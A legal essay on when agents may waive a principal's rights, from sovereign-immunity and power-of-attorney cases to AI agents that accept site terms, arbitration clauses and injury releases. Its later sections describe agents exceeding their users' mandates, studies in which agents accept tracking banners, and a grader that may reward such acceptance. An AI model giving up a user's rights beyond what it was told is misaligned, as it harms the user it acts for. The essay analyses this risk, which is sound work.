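The Supreme Court used to be more willing to hold states to their lawyers' conduct. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a state joined a federal lawsuit to claim a disputed sum of money, and the Court held that the state had given up its immunity by doing so. In *Gunter v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad* (1906), South Carolina had defended a tax case on the merits and lost, and the Court held that it could not raise immunity when the railroad returned to court to enforce the judgment.

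The U.S. Supreme Court took a different approach in *Ford Motor Co. v. Department of Treasury of Indiana* (1945). Ford had sued in federal court for a refund of state taxes. Indiana's attorney general defended the case on the merits and won in two courts, then argued for the first time in the Supreme Court that the state was immune. Indiana conceded that its officials had waived the immunity if they had the power to do so, and Justice Reed looked to state law to find out whether they had that power.

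Reed concluded that Indiana's officials did not have the power to consent to the suit. The state's constitution let the legislature consent to suits by general law but prohibited special acts allowing individual ones. Reed thought a legislature under that restriction was unlikely to have let officials decide case by case. State law required the attorney general to defend the state in court, but that duty did not include the power to consent on its behalf. The Court ordered the case dismissed, although two lower courts had already decided it on the merits.

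This rule could also keep a state out of a federal court that it wanted to use. In 1997 a group of Alaskans was suing the United States, claiming that the federal government owned the tidelands in the Tongass National Forest. Federal ownership would have helped them claim a legal priority for their trade in herring roe. Alaska wanted to join the case and prove that the state owned the tidelands. It could not easily bring its own suit, because a plaintiff can sue the federal government over title only if the government claims an interest, and the government had avoided taking a position. But the federal government's lawyer warned that he would object to Alaska's joining by citing the state's own immunity, and a federal court in Alaska had twice ruled that the state's attorney general could not waive it.

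The Alaska Legislature's *House Bill No. 120* (1997) proposed to solve the problem by giving the attorney general express authority. The House Judiciary Committee's version would have let him waive the immunity in cases about the state's title to submerged land. He could also have waived it when the state wanted to shift part of the blame for an injury to the federal government, which can be sued for such injuries only in federal court. About 150 residents of Hooper Bay were then suing Alaska over excess fluoride in the public water supply, which had caused one death and many illnesses. The state thought federal agencies were partly at fault.

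The power would have expired on January 1, 1999, without affecting waivers already made in continuing cases. This grant of authority was very precise. But the judge in the tidelands case had agreed to wait only until February 14, so Alaska had only days to secure enough support for a new statute to defend its claim to its own land.

### Why going to court counts as consent

The Supreme Court abandoned the *Ford* approach in a case about a professor's personnel file. In 1997 a student at Kennesaw State University in Georgia accused Paul Lapides of sexual harassment. The university found no corroborating evidence and did not discipline him, but he said that officials had placed damaging letters in his file. He sued the state university system and several officials in a Georgia court. Georgia's attorney general removed the case to federal court for the defendants, then argued that the state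 was immune there because it had consented by statute to such state-law claims only in its own courts.

The appeals court was troubled by this but accepted the argument because no Georgia law expressly authorized the attorney general to waive immunity. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Lapides v. Board of Regents of University System of Georgia et al* (2002). Justice Stephen Breyer held that removing the case waived Georgia's immunity from suit in federal court, and the Court overruled *Ford* to the extent it was inconsistent. Dubrowski (2014), in *Lapides v. Board of Regents of the University of Georgia*, recounts that Breyer thought it "anomalous" for a state to invoke the power of the federal courts over a case and deny that power at the same time.

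The Court's main concern was unfairness. If an attorney general's lack of authority could undo his choice of court, a state could argue a case on the merits, keep the judgment if it won and claim immunity if it lost. Georgia said it had moved the case for a harmless reason, to give the individual officials better rights of appeal. Breyer answered that motives are hard to judge and that rules about jurisdiction should be clear.

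Georgia also relied on *College Savings Bank*, in which the Court had refused to infer a state's consent from its business activities. But a business can sell a product without thinking about lawsuits, while a lawyer who removes a case is expressly asking a federal court to hear it. Breyer's rule is therefore compatible with requiring clear consent, even though no statute contains that consent. The Court still required the attorney general to have the power to represent the state in the litigation, but not a separate power to waive immunity.

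The Justice Department supported Lapides and gave two further reasons for this rule. Federal judges would find it awkward to question a state's lawyer about his authority under state law, and a state that dislikes the rule can order its lawyers to stay out of federal court. On this reasoning, Alaska probably would not have needed its bill, because joining the tidelands case would have been enough.

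The Department argued in a footnote that the rule should not apply to its own lawyers, because the Constitution gives Congress control of federal money and does not similarly reserve a state's immunity to its legislature. That difference explains why the rules differ, but it does not resolve the complaint about fairness. Munro lost his claim because he had relied on the government's lawyer, while Georgia's tactics would only have sent Lapides back to a state court.

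*Lapides* concerned claims that Georgia already allowed in its own courts. It left open what happens when a state removes a case to federal court but would have been immune in either court. Michael Lombardo, who worked at a Pennsylvania home for disabled people, sued the state under the federal age discrimination law, saying it had denied him a promotion because of his age. Pennsylvania removed the case and then claimed immunity. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled for the state, holding that removal waives a state's objection to the federal court but not its immunity from liability.

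The federal appeals courts disagree about how much immunity a state waives by removing a case to federal court. Dubrowski thinks removal should waive the immunity altogether and points out that Breyer wrote of removing a "case", not particular claims. Texas wanted a narrower rule, and its Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to resolve the question. The Pennsylvania court's answer, which the Justice Department had proposed in *Lapides*, seems to fit the unfairness better, because Georgia was trying to regain a protection it had given up in its own courts, while Pennsylvania was claiming one it would have had if the case had stayed in state court.

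### A tribe's signature

A government can also consent in a contract. In 1993 the Citizen Band Potawatomi Tribe hired C & L Enterprises to roof a building the tribe owned outside its reservation in Oklahoma. The tribe then chose a different type of roof and gave the work to another company. The contract provided for disputes to go to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, and allowed judgment on the award in "any court having jurisdiction thereof". C & L won an award and asked an Oklahoma court to enforce it.

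The state appeals court thought the contract seemed to show a willingness to be sued but did not waive the tribe's immunity clearly enough. In *C & L Enterprises, Inc. v. Citizen Band Potawatomi Indian Tribe of Oklahoma* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed that a tribe's waiver must be "clear", but found this one clear even though it did not mention immunity. An agreement to arbitrate and to let a court enforce the result would mean little if the tribe could not be taken to court. The contract also adopted the law of the place where the building stood, which pointed to Oklahoma's courts. Because the tribe had supplied the form contract, it could hardly claim that the clause was a surprise.

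The Court had been much stricter in *Great Northern*, where it read almost the same phrase about jurisdiction in an Oklahoma statute as covering only the state's own courts. In *C & L*, it was interpreting the tribe's promise to a particular company in exchange for work.

The tribe also argued that the people who signed the contract had no authority to do so. Ginsburg declined to consider this because the tribe had not raised it in the Oklahoma courts. Her opinion therefore establishes that a signed contract can be clear enough to waive a tribe's immunity, but not who has the power to sign one. The federal government avoids the problem by regulation. The Justice Department's brief in the case, *C & L Enterprises, Inc. v. Citizen Potawatomi Nation*, quotes a rule that the Department's consent to arbitration "is not a waiver of sovereign immunity" unless it expressly says so.

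### Actual and apparent authority

Private law starts with the relationship between an agent and a principal, the person the agent acts for. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized the main rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts often follow it, although it is not itself law.

An agent has actual authority to do something when the principal's words or conduct lead the agent to believe, reasonably in context, that the principal wants it done. That authority covers what the principal has asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. An agent who knows what the principal meant cannot rely on a more convenient reading.

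An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The agent's own claim to have permission is not enough.

Suppose a restaurant owner tells an equipment company that her manager handles all her leases. She then privately tells the manager to pay no more than $500 a month for an oven, and he signs a lease at $600. He had no actual authority to agree to that price, but the owner is probably bound because the company reasonably relied on what she had told it. She can try to recover the extra cost from the manager. If she had told the company nothing and it had taken the manager's word that he had authority, she would not be bound unless she later approved the lease knowing the important facts.

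Suppose the lease is within the price limit but contains a confession-of-judgment clause, which allows the company to obtain a court judgment against the owner without a trial. According to a comment in the Restatement, a reasonable agent should consider whether the principal meant to authorize acts that are separate from the requested transaction and "fraught with major legal implications", such as confessing judgment. The manager should therefore consider whether the owner meant to authorize the clause, even though signing the company's form may seem to be part of leasing an oven.

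This is weaker than a clear-statement rule, because the owner does not have to mention such clauses expressly. Her other instructions or past dealings may show that she accepts them. But the more legal rights the principal would lose through an act, the less an agent can safely assume from a general instruction.

Munro relied on a government lawyer who seemed to know the rules, so he would have needed something like apparent authority. That doctrine generally does not bind the United States. People who deal with a federal official take the risk that the official has exceeded the powers granted by law.

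### What a lawyer can give up

Lawyers are agents with unusually broad powers, but the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct require them to follow the client's decision on whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

Hiring a lawyer does not usually give the lawyer even apparent authority to settle. In *Fennell v. TLB Kent Co.* (1989), a worker's lawyer agreed by telephone to settle a discrimination suit for $10,000, but the worker rejected the deal. A federal appeals court held that hiring the lawyer was not enough to bind the worker to the settlement. The employer needed some sign from the worker himself that the lawyer could accept an offer.

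A lawyer controls most other decisions in a case. In *New York v. Hill* (2000), New York had charged Michael Hill, a prisoner in Ohio, with murder and robbery. Under an agreement between the states, New York had to try him within 180 days of his request for a trial, not counting certain delays. At a hearing in January 1995, the judge suggested a trial date of May 1, which was after the deadline, and Hill's lawyer replied, "That will be fine, Your Honor." Hill later asked the court to dismiss the charges because the time had run out. It refused, and a jury convicted him.

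New York's highest court ordered the charges dismissed, reasoning that the lawyer had merely accepted the date. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a defendant must personally waive certain fundamental rights, such as the right to a lawyer, but that a lawyer can waive many others. Scheduling belongs to the lawyer, who can best judge whether a delay will help the defense. A trial could hardly proceed if every such decision needed the client's approval. Scalia also refused to distinguish between proposing a late date and accepting one, because that distinction would let a defendant agree to a delay and later use it to escape prosecution.

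The division between settlement and procedure does not always match what is at stake. A lawyer who needs the client's permission to settle a claim for $10,000 can still lose the whole claim by neglecting it. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), a lawyer missed a pretrial conference and the trial judge dismissed his client's injury suit. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the client had chosen the lawyer and could not avoid the consequences of the lawyer's acts or omissions. Irwin lost his discrimination suit for a similar reason while his lawyer was abroad.

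A client in that position can sue the lawyer for malpractice. This may be poor compensation, but a different rule would make the other side suffer for the errors of a lawyer it did not choose. The decision to settle is easier to reserve for the client because it comes at an identifiable moment, when the lawyer can usually telephone and ask.

### Powers of attorney

Someone acting under a power of attorney often cannot consult the principal, the person who granted it. The document authorizes another person, often a relative, to manage the principal's affairs, sometimes after the principal can no longer do so. More than half the states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission completed in 2006.

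The Act requires an express grant of authority for a short list of acts. They include:

- making gifts;
- creating, changing or ending a trust during the principal's life;
- changing who will inherit an account or receive an insurance payment;
- giving up the principal's right to a survivor's benefit under a pension;
- delegating the agent's authority to someone else.

Even a document that lets the agent do everything the principal could do does not cover these acts. The Act's standard form lists them separately and has the principal initial each one. The drafters chose them because they could greatly reduce the principal's property or change who inherits it, and the form includes a warning about this.

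A general grant of authority over "claims and litigation" allows an agent to settle a lawsuit, accept a compromise or submit a claim to arbitration. The agent can therefore give up a valuable claim without specific authorization, although giving away a modest sum requires it.

The difference makes sense because a gift brings the principal nothing in return and may benefit the agent's family. A settlement usually brings money or ends a risk, and someone must be able to agree to one for a person who has lost the capacity to decide. The agent must also act as the principal would reasonably expect, or in the principal's best interest if those expectations are unknown. An agent who accepts a bad offer may have to compensate the principal even if the settlement stands.

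### Kentucky's rule for nursing homes

Kentucky's highest court tried to require express authority for agreeing to arbitration as well. In 2008, Joe Wellner and Olive Clark moved into a nursing home operated by Kindred Nursing Centers. Wellner's wife and Clark's daughter, acting under powers of attorney, each signed an agreement to send any future claim about the resident's stay to arbitration. Both residents died the next year, and their estates sued Kindred in state court, alleging that poor care had caused the deaths. Kindred argued that the agreements barred the suits.

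The two powers of attorney were worded differently. Beverly Wellner could "institute legal proceedings" and make contracts "in relation to both real and personal property". Janis Clark had full power to handle "all matters" affecting her mother "in any possible way". In *Extendicare Homes, Inc. v. Whisman* (2015), which also decided a third case, the Kentucky Supreme Court thought the Wellner document did not cover arbitration. It found the Clark document so broad that it would be "impossible to say" that the document did not cover arbitration.

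The court nevertheless refused to enforce either agreement. It held that an agent could give up the principal's right to a judge or jury only if the power of attorney expressly said so. The state's constitution calls the right to a jury "sacred" and "inviolate", words it uses for no other right. Three justices dissented because they thought the rule singled out arbitration.

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes an agreement to arbitrate valid unless there are grounds "for the revocation of any contract". A state can refuse to enforce such an agreement because of fraud, for example, since fraud would defeat other contracts too. Federal law displaces any state rule that treats arbitration agreements worse than other contracts.

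In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kindred Nursing Centers L. P. v. Clark* (2017), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for seven justices, held that Kentucky's rule singled out arbitration agreements, which a rule can do without mentioning arbitration. The main feature of an arbitration agreement is that the parties give up the right to a court and a jury, so a special requirement for agreements that give up those rights is a special requirement for arbitration.

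The Kentucky court had said that the rule would protect other fundamental rights too. An agent would need express authority to give up the principal's freedom of worship, or to commit the principal to an arranged marriage or personal servitude. Kagan was not persuaded. Agents rarely sign contracts like these, so she compared the rule to one that applied to "arbitration agreements and black swans". Kentucky's constitution also protects property and free speech, yet the court had not suggested that an agent needed express authority to sell the principal's furniture or sign a confidentiality agreement.

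In a footnote, Kagan made the more telling point that nothing in Kentucky law seemed to require express authority for an agent to settle a lawsuit or agree to a trial without a jury, although both also give up the right to a jury trial. This undermined the claim that the state was protecting the right itself.

The federal Act does not let a state make arbitration harder to agree to merely because the state has a sensible reason for concern. Kentucky could have defended its distinction between settlement and arbitration by arguing that someone settling a claim knows what has happened and what the other side is offering, whereas Beverly Wellner and Janis Clark gave up access to the courts before anyone had been hurt. But arbitration changes who decides a claim, while settlement ends it, so it is not obvious in which case a person gives up more.

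The families also argued that the Act applies only after a valid agreement exists, so states could set their own rules for forming one. Kagan replied that the Act covers whether an agreement is "valid" as well as whether it is enforceable. Otherwise a state could defeat the Act by declaring everyone incompetent to sign an arbitration agreement. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* describes its brief for the families, which argued that the Act exists to enforce arbitration only where people have actually consented to it. That is a good reason to respect ordinary agency law, but Kentucky had found that this law allowed Janis Clark to sign.

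Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he believes the Act does not apply in state courts, and Justice Neil Gorsuch took no part. Mann wrote in *Justices rebuff Kentucky rule invalidating arbitration agreements signed under power of attorney* that the result would surprise anyone who had expected the Court to protect arbitration less after Scalia's death.

### What Kindred leaves standing

The decision bound the Clark estate to arbitration but did not settle the Wellner case. The U.S. Supreme Court could not tell whether the invalid rule had influenced the state court's narrow reading of the Wellner document, so it sent the case back.

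In *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Wellner* (2017), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that its reading was independent of the rule. Disputing's blog post *Kentucky Supreme Court Revisits Nursing Home Arbitration Case Overturned by SCOTUS* quotes the opinion and gives the court's reasons: the arbitration agreement did not concern Joe Wellner's property, and he had no existing claim for his wife to enforce. His estate could therefore stay in court, while Clark's could not, because of a difference in wording that probably neither family had noticed.

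The Kentucky court also repeated an earlier statement that authority to waive access to the courts "is not to be inferred lightly", which is close to the Restatement's comment about acts with major legal consequences. Applying that caution to every serious collateral act should be consistent with *Kindred*, since Kagan wrote that states may adopt new rules that really apply generally. But a court that applies it only to arbitration brings back the rejected rule in a less visible form. It is hard to tell which is happening from one decision about one document.

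Later cases have continued to depend on small differences in wording. In *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Powell*, decided by the Kentucky Court of Appeals, a nursing home resident had authorized Terrell Powell to "make contracts, lease, sell or convey any real or personal property". The phrase resembles the one in the Wellner document, but "make contracts" can be read as a separate power not limited to property. Lexis Legal News (2019) reported that the court found the document broad enough to cover arbitration. The court sent all the claims about the resident's care to arbitration except the one for wrongful death. Kentucky treats that claim as belonging to the surviving relatives, so the resident could not give it up, either personally or through an agent.

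*Kindred* does not affect rules about other kinds of waiver. A state can still require express authority before an agent gives away property or a pension right, as the Uniform Power of Attorney Act does, but adding arbitration to that list would probably conflict with *Kindred*. The state could instead require express authority for every agreement that gives up the right to go to court, including settlements. Kagan's reasoning leaves doubt about whether even that rule would be general enough, and it would prevent many agents from settling claims for people who can no longer decide for themselves.

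Individuals have more freedom than the state does, because nothing in *Kindred* prevents someone from writing in a power of attorney that the agent may not agree to arbitration. The agent would then lack actual authority to do so by the principal's own choice, and a nursing home that had read the document could not reasonably believe the agent had that authority.

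## AI agents that accept terms and sign away claims

Someone who signs a power of attorney can list what a relative may and may not agree to. But people who give a chore to an AI agent, a system that takes actions for a user or an organization, often type only a sentence or two. Suppose a man's blender shatters and cuts his hand, and he asks an agent to get his money back. The agent logs in to his account on the manufacturer's website, accepts a pop-up privacy notice, ticks a box agreeing to the site's terms, and accepts the company's offer of a $90 refund.

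He may have lost a right with each click. The privacy notice may let the company and its advertisers track him. The terms may send every dispute to arbitration and forbid him to join a class action, in which many customers sue together. The refund form may contain a release, an agreement to give up a legal claim, that covers his injured hand as well as the price of the blender. He asked for none of this and may not find out until he talks to a lawyer.

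A company takes a similar risk when it lets a chatbot answer customers. If the chatbot promises a refund that the company's rules do not allow, the company may lose a defense it would otherwise have had.

Earlier software usually left the final click to the user. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes AI agents as working inside the user's account, where they can compare options, fill in forms and carry out multi-step tasks. The paper calls an agent's authority "derivative" because it is limited to what the account holder permits. But the manufacturer sees only activity from the man's account and usually cannot tell what he permitted.

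### Contracts that no person has read

American law dealt with part of this problem before AI agents existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is meant to make electronic contracts and signatures as valid as paper ones. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual". Both the man's AI agent and the website it is dealing with fit that definition.

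Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that a human must intend the contract at the moment it is formed. They explained in their official comments that the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comments this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* enacts the section 14 rule in nearly the same words.

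The man therefore cannot escape the release just by showing that he never saw it. *Anumati* (2026), a paper on how AI agents accept the terms of online services, reads section 14 as binding people to contracts they know nothing about. The Act's preface supports that reading, as it states that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine". But the operative sections are less definite. Section 14 provides only that a contract "may" be formed and leaves its terms to ordinary contract law, and under section 9 the effect of a signature depends on the surrounding circumstances. A court could still find the release too unfair to enforce.

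A court could also decide that the website did not display the terms clearly enough for anyone to agree to them. That defense often helps people who overlooked a faint link, but it may work less well for someone whose agent can process all the text on a page in a moment.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also covers New York, has a similar rule with an express limit. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The hardest question is when a program's action is attributable to its user, and the Act leaves that to other law.

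### When the agent gets it wrong

Section 10 of the Uniform Act lets people undo some mistakes, mainly those they make when dealing with other people's machines. If the man had made a mistake on the manufacturer's website himself, and the site had given him no chance to prevent or correct it, he could have canceled the transaction. He would have had to notify the company promptly and return what he had received without benefiting from it. The parties cannot agree to give up this protection.

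The comments limit the right to human errors. When an electronic agent makes the mistake, the outcome depends on any security procedure the parties agreed to use and otherwise on the general law of mistake. If only one party was mistaken, that law usually helps them only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A company that receives a properly completed refund form has little reason to suspect a mistake.

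The release may not count as an error. The comments give the example of a buyer who types 1,000 when he wants 100. The man's agent entered nothing incorrectly, but it agreed to something he would have refused. The drafters also hoped section 10 would encourage companies to add a confirmation screen where customers could check an order before sending it, but an AI agent can click through that screen too.

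### A tool with no authority to exceed

The limits on a human agent's actual and apparent authority sometimes save the principal from a bad contract, so the man might have been better off if a person, even a careless one, had filled in the form. He would find it harder to rely on those limits when he used software. The Act's comments describe an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, and people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law, and quotes a comment to that effect from the Restatement of Agency. On this view, the software is a tool like a pen, and the man cannot argue that it exceeded its authority.

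The drafters left courts some room to avoid this result. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for them. *Governing AI Agents* raises the possibility of treating agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying agency rules to more autonomous systems. A judge who took that approach could ask what the man had actually authorized.

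A principal bound by a human agent's unauthorized act can at least try to recover the loss from the agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that agency law relies on penalties to discipline agents, and that these do not work on software. The man could try to sue the company that supplied his agent, but the paper expects suppliers to disclaim perfect operation in their terms, and he probably accepted such terms himself.

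Some researchers want websites to check an agent's permission directly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that would let a website confirm automatically that a user authorized an agent. This check could serve as an agreed security procedure under the Uniform Act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would have companies admit only registered agents and compare each request with the customer's mandate. The system would refuse a request outside the mandate or refer it to the customer, and the customer would get a record of everything the agent did.

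*Anumati* explains that existing protocols establish whether an agent may use a particular service, but not whether its user has accepted the service's terms. If the service later changes those terms, the agent may continue under the old ones while its user's legal exposure grows. Better credentials would help with this, but they would not settle the blender case, because the man's mandate, "Get my money back," does not address releases.

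### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An early ruling on an AI system's statements concerned the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver that day, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no such discount after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the discount within a week. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but they could not agree on a refund.

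Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and mostly won in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

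The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information. He did not hold that the chatbot had made a binding promise or waived the airline's rule, but the damages still came to the discount the chatbot had described. Air Canada also invoked its tariff terms but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether a suitable contract term would have protected it.

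In a message to fellow academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the case a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many more like it. The result contrasts sharply with *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, in which a Navy specialist's bad advice did not bind the Treasury. The Appropriations Clause, which protected the Treasury, does not cover a private airline.

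*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a situation with the same structure as *Moffatt* but with the risk reversed, in which a customer's AI agent gives consent that the customer later disowns. The paper notes that a company's usual identity checks establish who the customer is but provide no information about the agent.

The comparison favors the company less than it might seem to. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to trust an airline's own website. The blender manufacturer wrote the release and put it in a refund form, and it may know that software now completes many of those forms, so it would have a weaker claim that the agent's click misled it. But if the Uniform Act makes the click the man's own act, the company can argue that he made a contract, and it may not need to show that it was misled.

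### How web agents respond to consent screens

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested how AI agents respond to three purpose-built cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to allow tracking. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with ten trials per model for each banner. Every banner had a button to accept everything, but refusing required opening another menu.

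One banner sat at the bottom of the page, where an agent could ignore it and continue. Claude and Gemini each accepted it in all ten trials, while GPT-4o never did. Another banner used crude pressure, including a warning that an offer was about to expire and a claim that 97.3% of users chose full activation, and no model accepted it. No agent opened the detailed settings on any banner, so none used the option to refuse.

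People seldom refuse either. *Senseful Consense* (2026), which proposes simpler cookie banners, describes an earlier study in which 68% of users ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted all cookies, 5.3% rejected them all and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. Most people made no choice, whereas two of the three models accepted the banner at the bottom of the page every time. The comparison is rough because the banners differed. Ignoring or closing a banner is often better for privacy than accepting it, at least where the law requires consent before tracking.

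The experiment suggests that crude pressure may put an agent off while a polite request succeeds. A larger study, *SusBench* (Guo, 2025), fits this pattern. It inserted nine kinds of manipulative design, known as dark patterns, into 55 real consumer websites and created 313 tasks for agents. It also tested 29 people, most of whom did not notice that researchers had altered the pages. Both the agents and the people were especially susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and they resisted more obvious tricks. Legal terms often reach customers in similar ways, through a pre-ticked box, a confusing sentence or a link that few people open.

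Research of this kind mostly concerns manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covered six agents, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, and sixteen dark patterns, from obstruction to social engineering. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) compared how agents with different systems for planning, action and memory responded to dark patterns. But an agent may accept a plainly worded arbitration clause, which involves no trickery, simply because it cannot otherwise continue on the website. Tests of resistance to manipulation would not measure how often that happens.

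Some tests do not record what the agent agreed to. *BrowserArena* (2025) evaluates agents on real websites and uses a language model to grade how they handle pop-ups. The grader reports whether the agent found a banner, closed it and completed the task, so an agent that accepts all tracking gets the same result as one that refuses it. If developers used a measure like this to improve their agents, they could end up favoring acceptance, which often takes fewer clicks.

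### What developers' rules require

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, required an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" shared with the user. The scope covered the goals the agent could pursue, the side effects the user would accept, and the points at which the agent had to stop for approval. The agent needed permission to go beyond it, even when doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest. It also had to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. An agent asked to clean up an inbox, for example, should show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them, and should archive old promotions instead of deleting them.

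In general terms, these rules cover the blender case. A release is hard to undo, and losing an injury claim is the kind of "unexpected, durable" harm that OpenAI wanted its models to avoid. But the side effects it listed, such as spending money, sending emails, deleting files and sharing sensitive data, included no legal commitments. OpenAI also suggested recording the scope in a standard form with fields for permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. A user would have to put any instruction about legal rights in the form's space for additional details.

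In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent confirms the dates, the hotel's location and a budget of $4,000 before booking. Airlines and hotels normally attach terms on refunds and disputes to each reservation, but the agent's summary doesn't mention any. OpenAI had a reason to keep such summaries short, as it warned that repeated requests to approve trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

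OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition adds guidance on using past conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person wants. An agent with a long record of a user's choices might therefore have more grounds for guessing whether that user would accept a release.

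The new edition also limits what an agent may do with such a guess. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that tells the model to consider how users might respond if they knew more or thought longer, and to help them reflect. The model should not treat its prediction of their eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". Even if an agent correctly predicted that most people with a broken blender would take the $90, this passage would require it to leave a decision about the injury claim to the man.

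OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which neither users nor developers can override, to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reported an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference because users could already authorize side effects. The change may matter more for companies that build products on OpenAI's models. The 2025 edition let both developers and users override user-level rules, and Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. So a company could apparently tell its shopping agent to give less weight to side effects, but it would have to do so explicitly, because hints from context can override only guidelines, the weakest class of rules.

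Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Under Anthropic's approach, whether Claude accepts a release probably depends more on its own judgment of whether that would be right for the user.

A developer's written rules do not show how its agents actually behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its production models did "not yet fully reflect" the document. The cookie-banner experiment cannot show whether agents follow the current rules either, because it was published in July 2025, before both editions, and tested models that their developers have since replaced.

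## Whether an AI agent should need explicit instruction to waive a right

A developer could adapt the unequivocal-expression requirement into a rule that a general instruction to carry out a task does not authorize an AI agent to give up its principal's legal protections. These are claims, defenses, access to a court or jury, and rights to keep information private. The principal could authorize a waiver by naming the protection or by using other words that leave no reasonable doubt that they mean to give it up. For example, an agent told "Get my money back" could not release the principal's injury claim, but it could if told "Take the $90 even if I can't sue over my hand."

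The rule governs how the agent behaves and does not affect whether a contract is valid. If an agent breaks the rule and signs, a court still has to decide under ordinary law whether the user is bound. For the same reason, the rule should not conflict with *Kindred*, which limits the special requirements that states can place on arbitration agreements but leaves people and companies free to tell their own software what not to sign.

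### Agency law and legal interpretation applied to AI

Several authors have applied agency law or methods of legal interpretation to AI, but none of the works discussed here proposes this rule. The rule, the comparison with sovereign immunity and the worked example are extrapolations from their ideas.

*Governing AI Agents* begins with the problem that ordinary instructions leave gaps. A user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website without specifying the website, the customers or the kinds of deals the agent may make. A human agent would have to infer what the principal reasonably wanted and, in some circumstances, ask. According to the article, simple rules, such as a ban on illegal conduct, should help AI agents too, but the agents will probably also need "more subtle interpretive rules." It suggests a duty of loyalty to the user, and training that leaves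 agents uncertain about the user's goals so that they ask more often. A rule about waivers would be narrower and easier to check than either.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses agents that break the law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the paper proposes that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would advance the principal's goals, and could seek help in difficult cases. This would not have protected the man with the broken blender, because signing a release is legal.

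The closest work on interpretation is *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which tests two ways to make language models apply written rules more consistently. One uses prompts inspired by the canons that judges use to interpret statutes, and the other rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous. Both showed some promise. A clear-statement rule is also a canon, so a developer could put one in a prompt, but it would apply to the user's instructions instead of the developer's rules.

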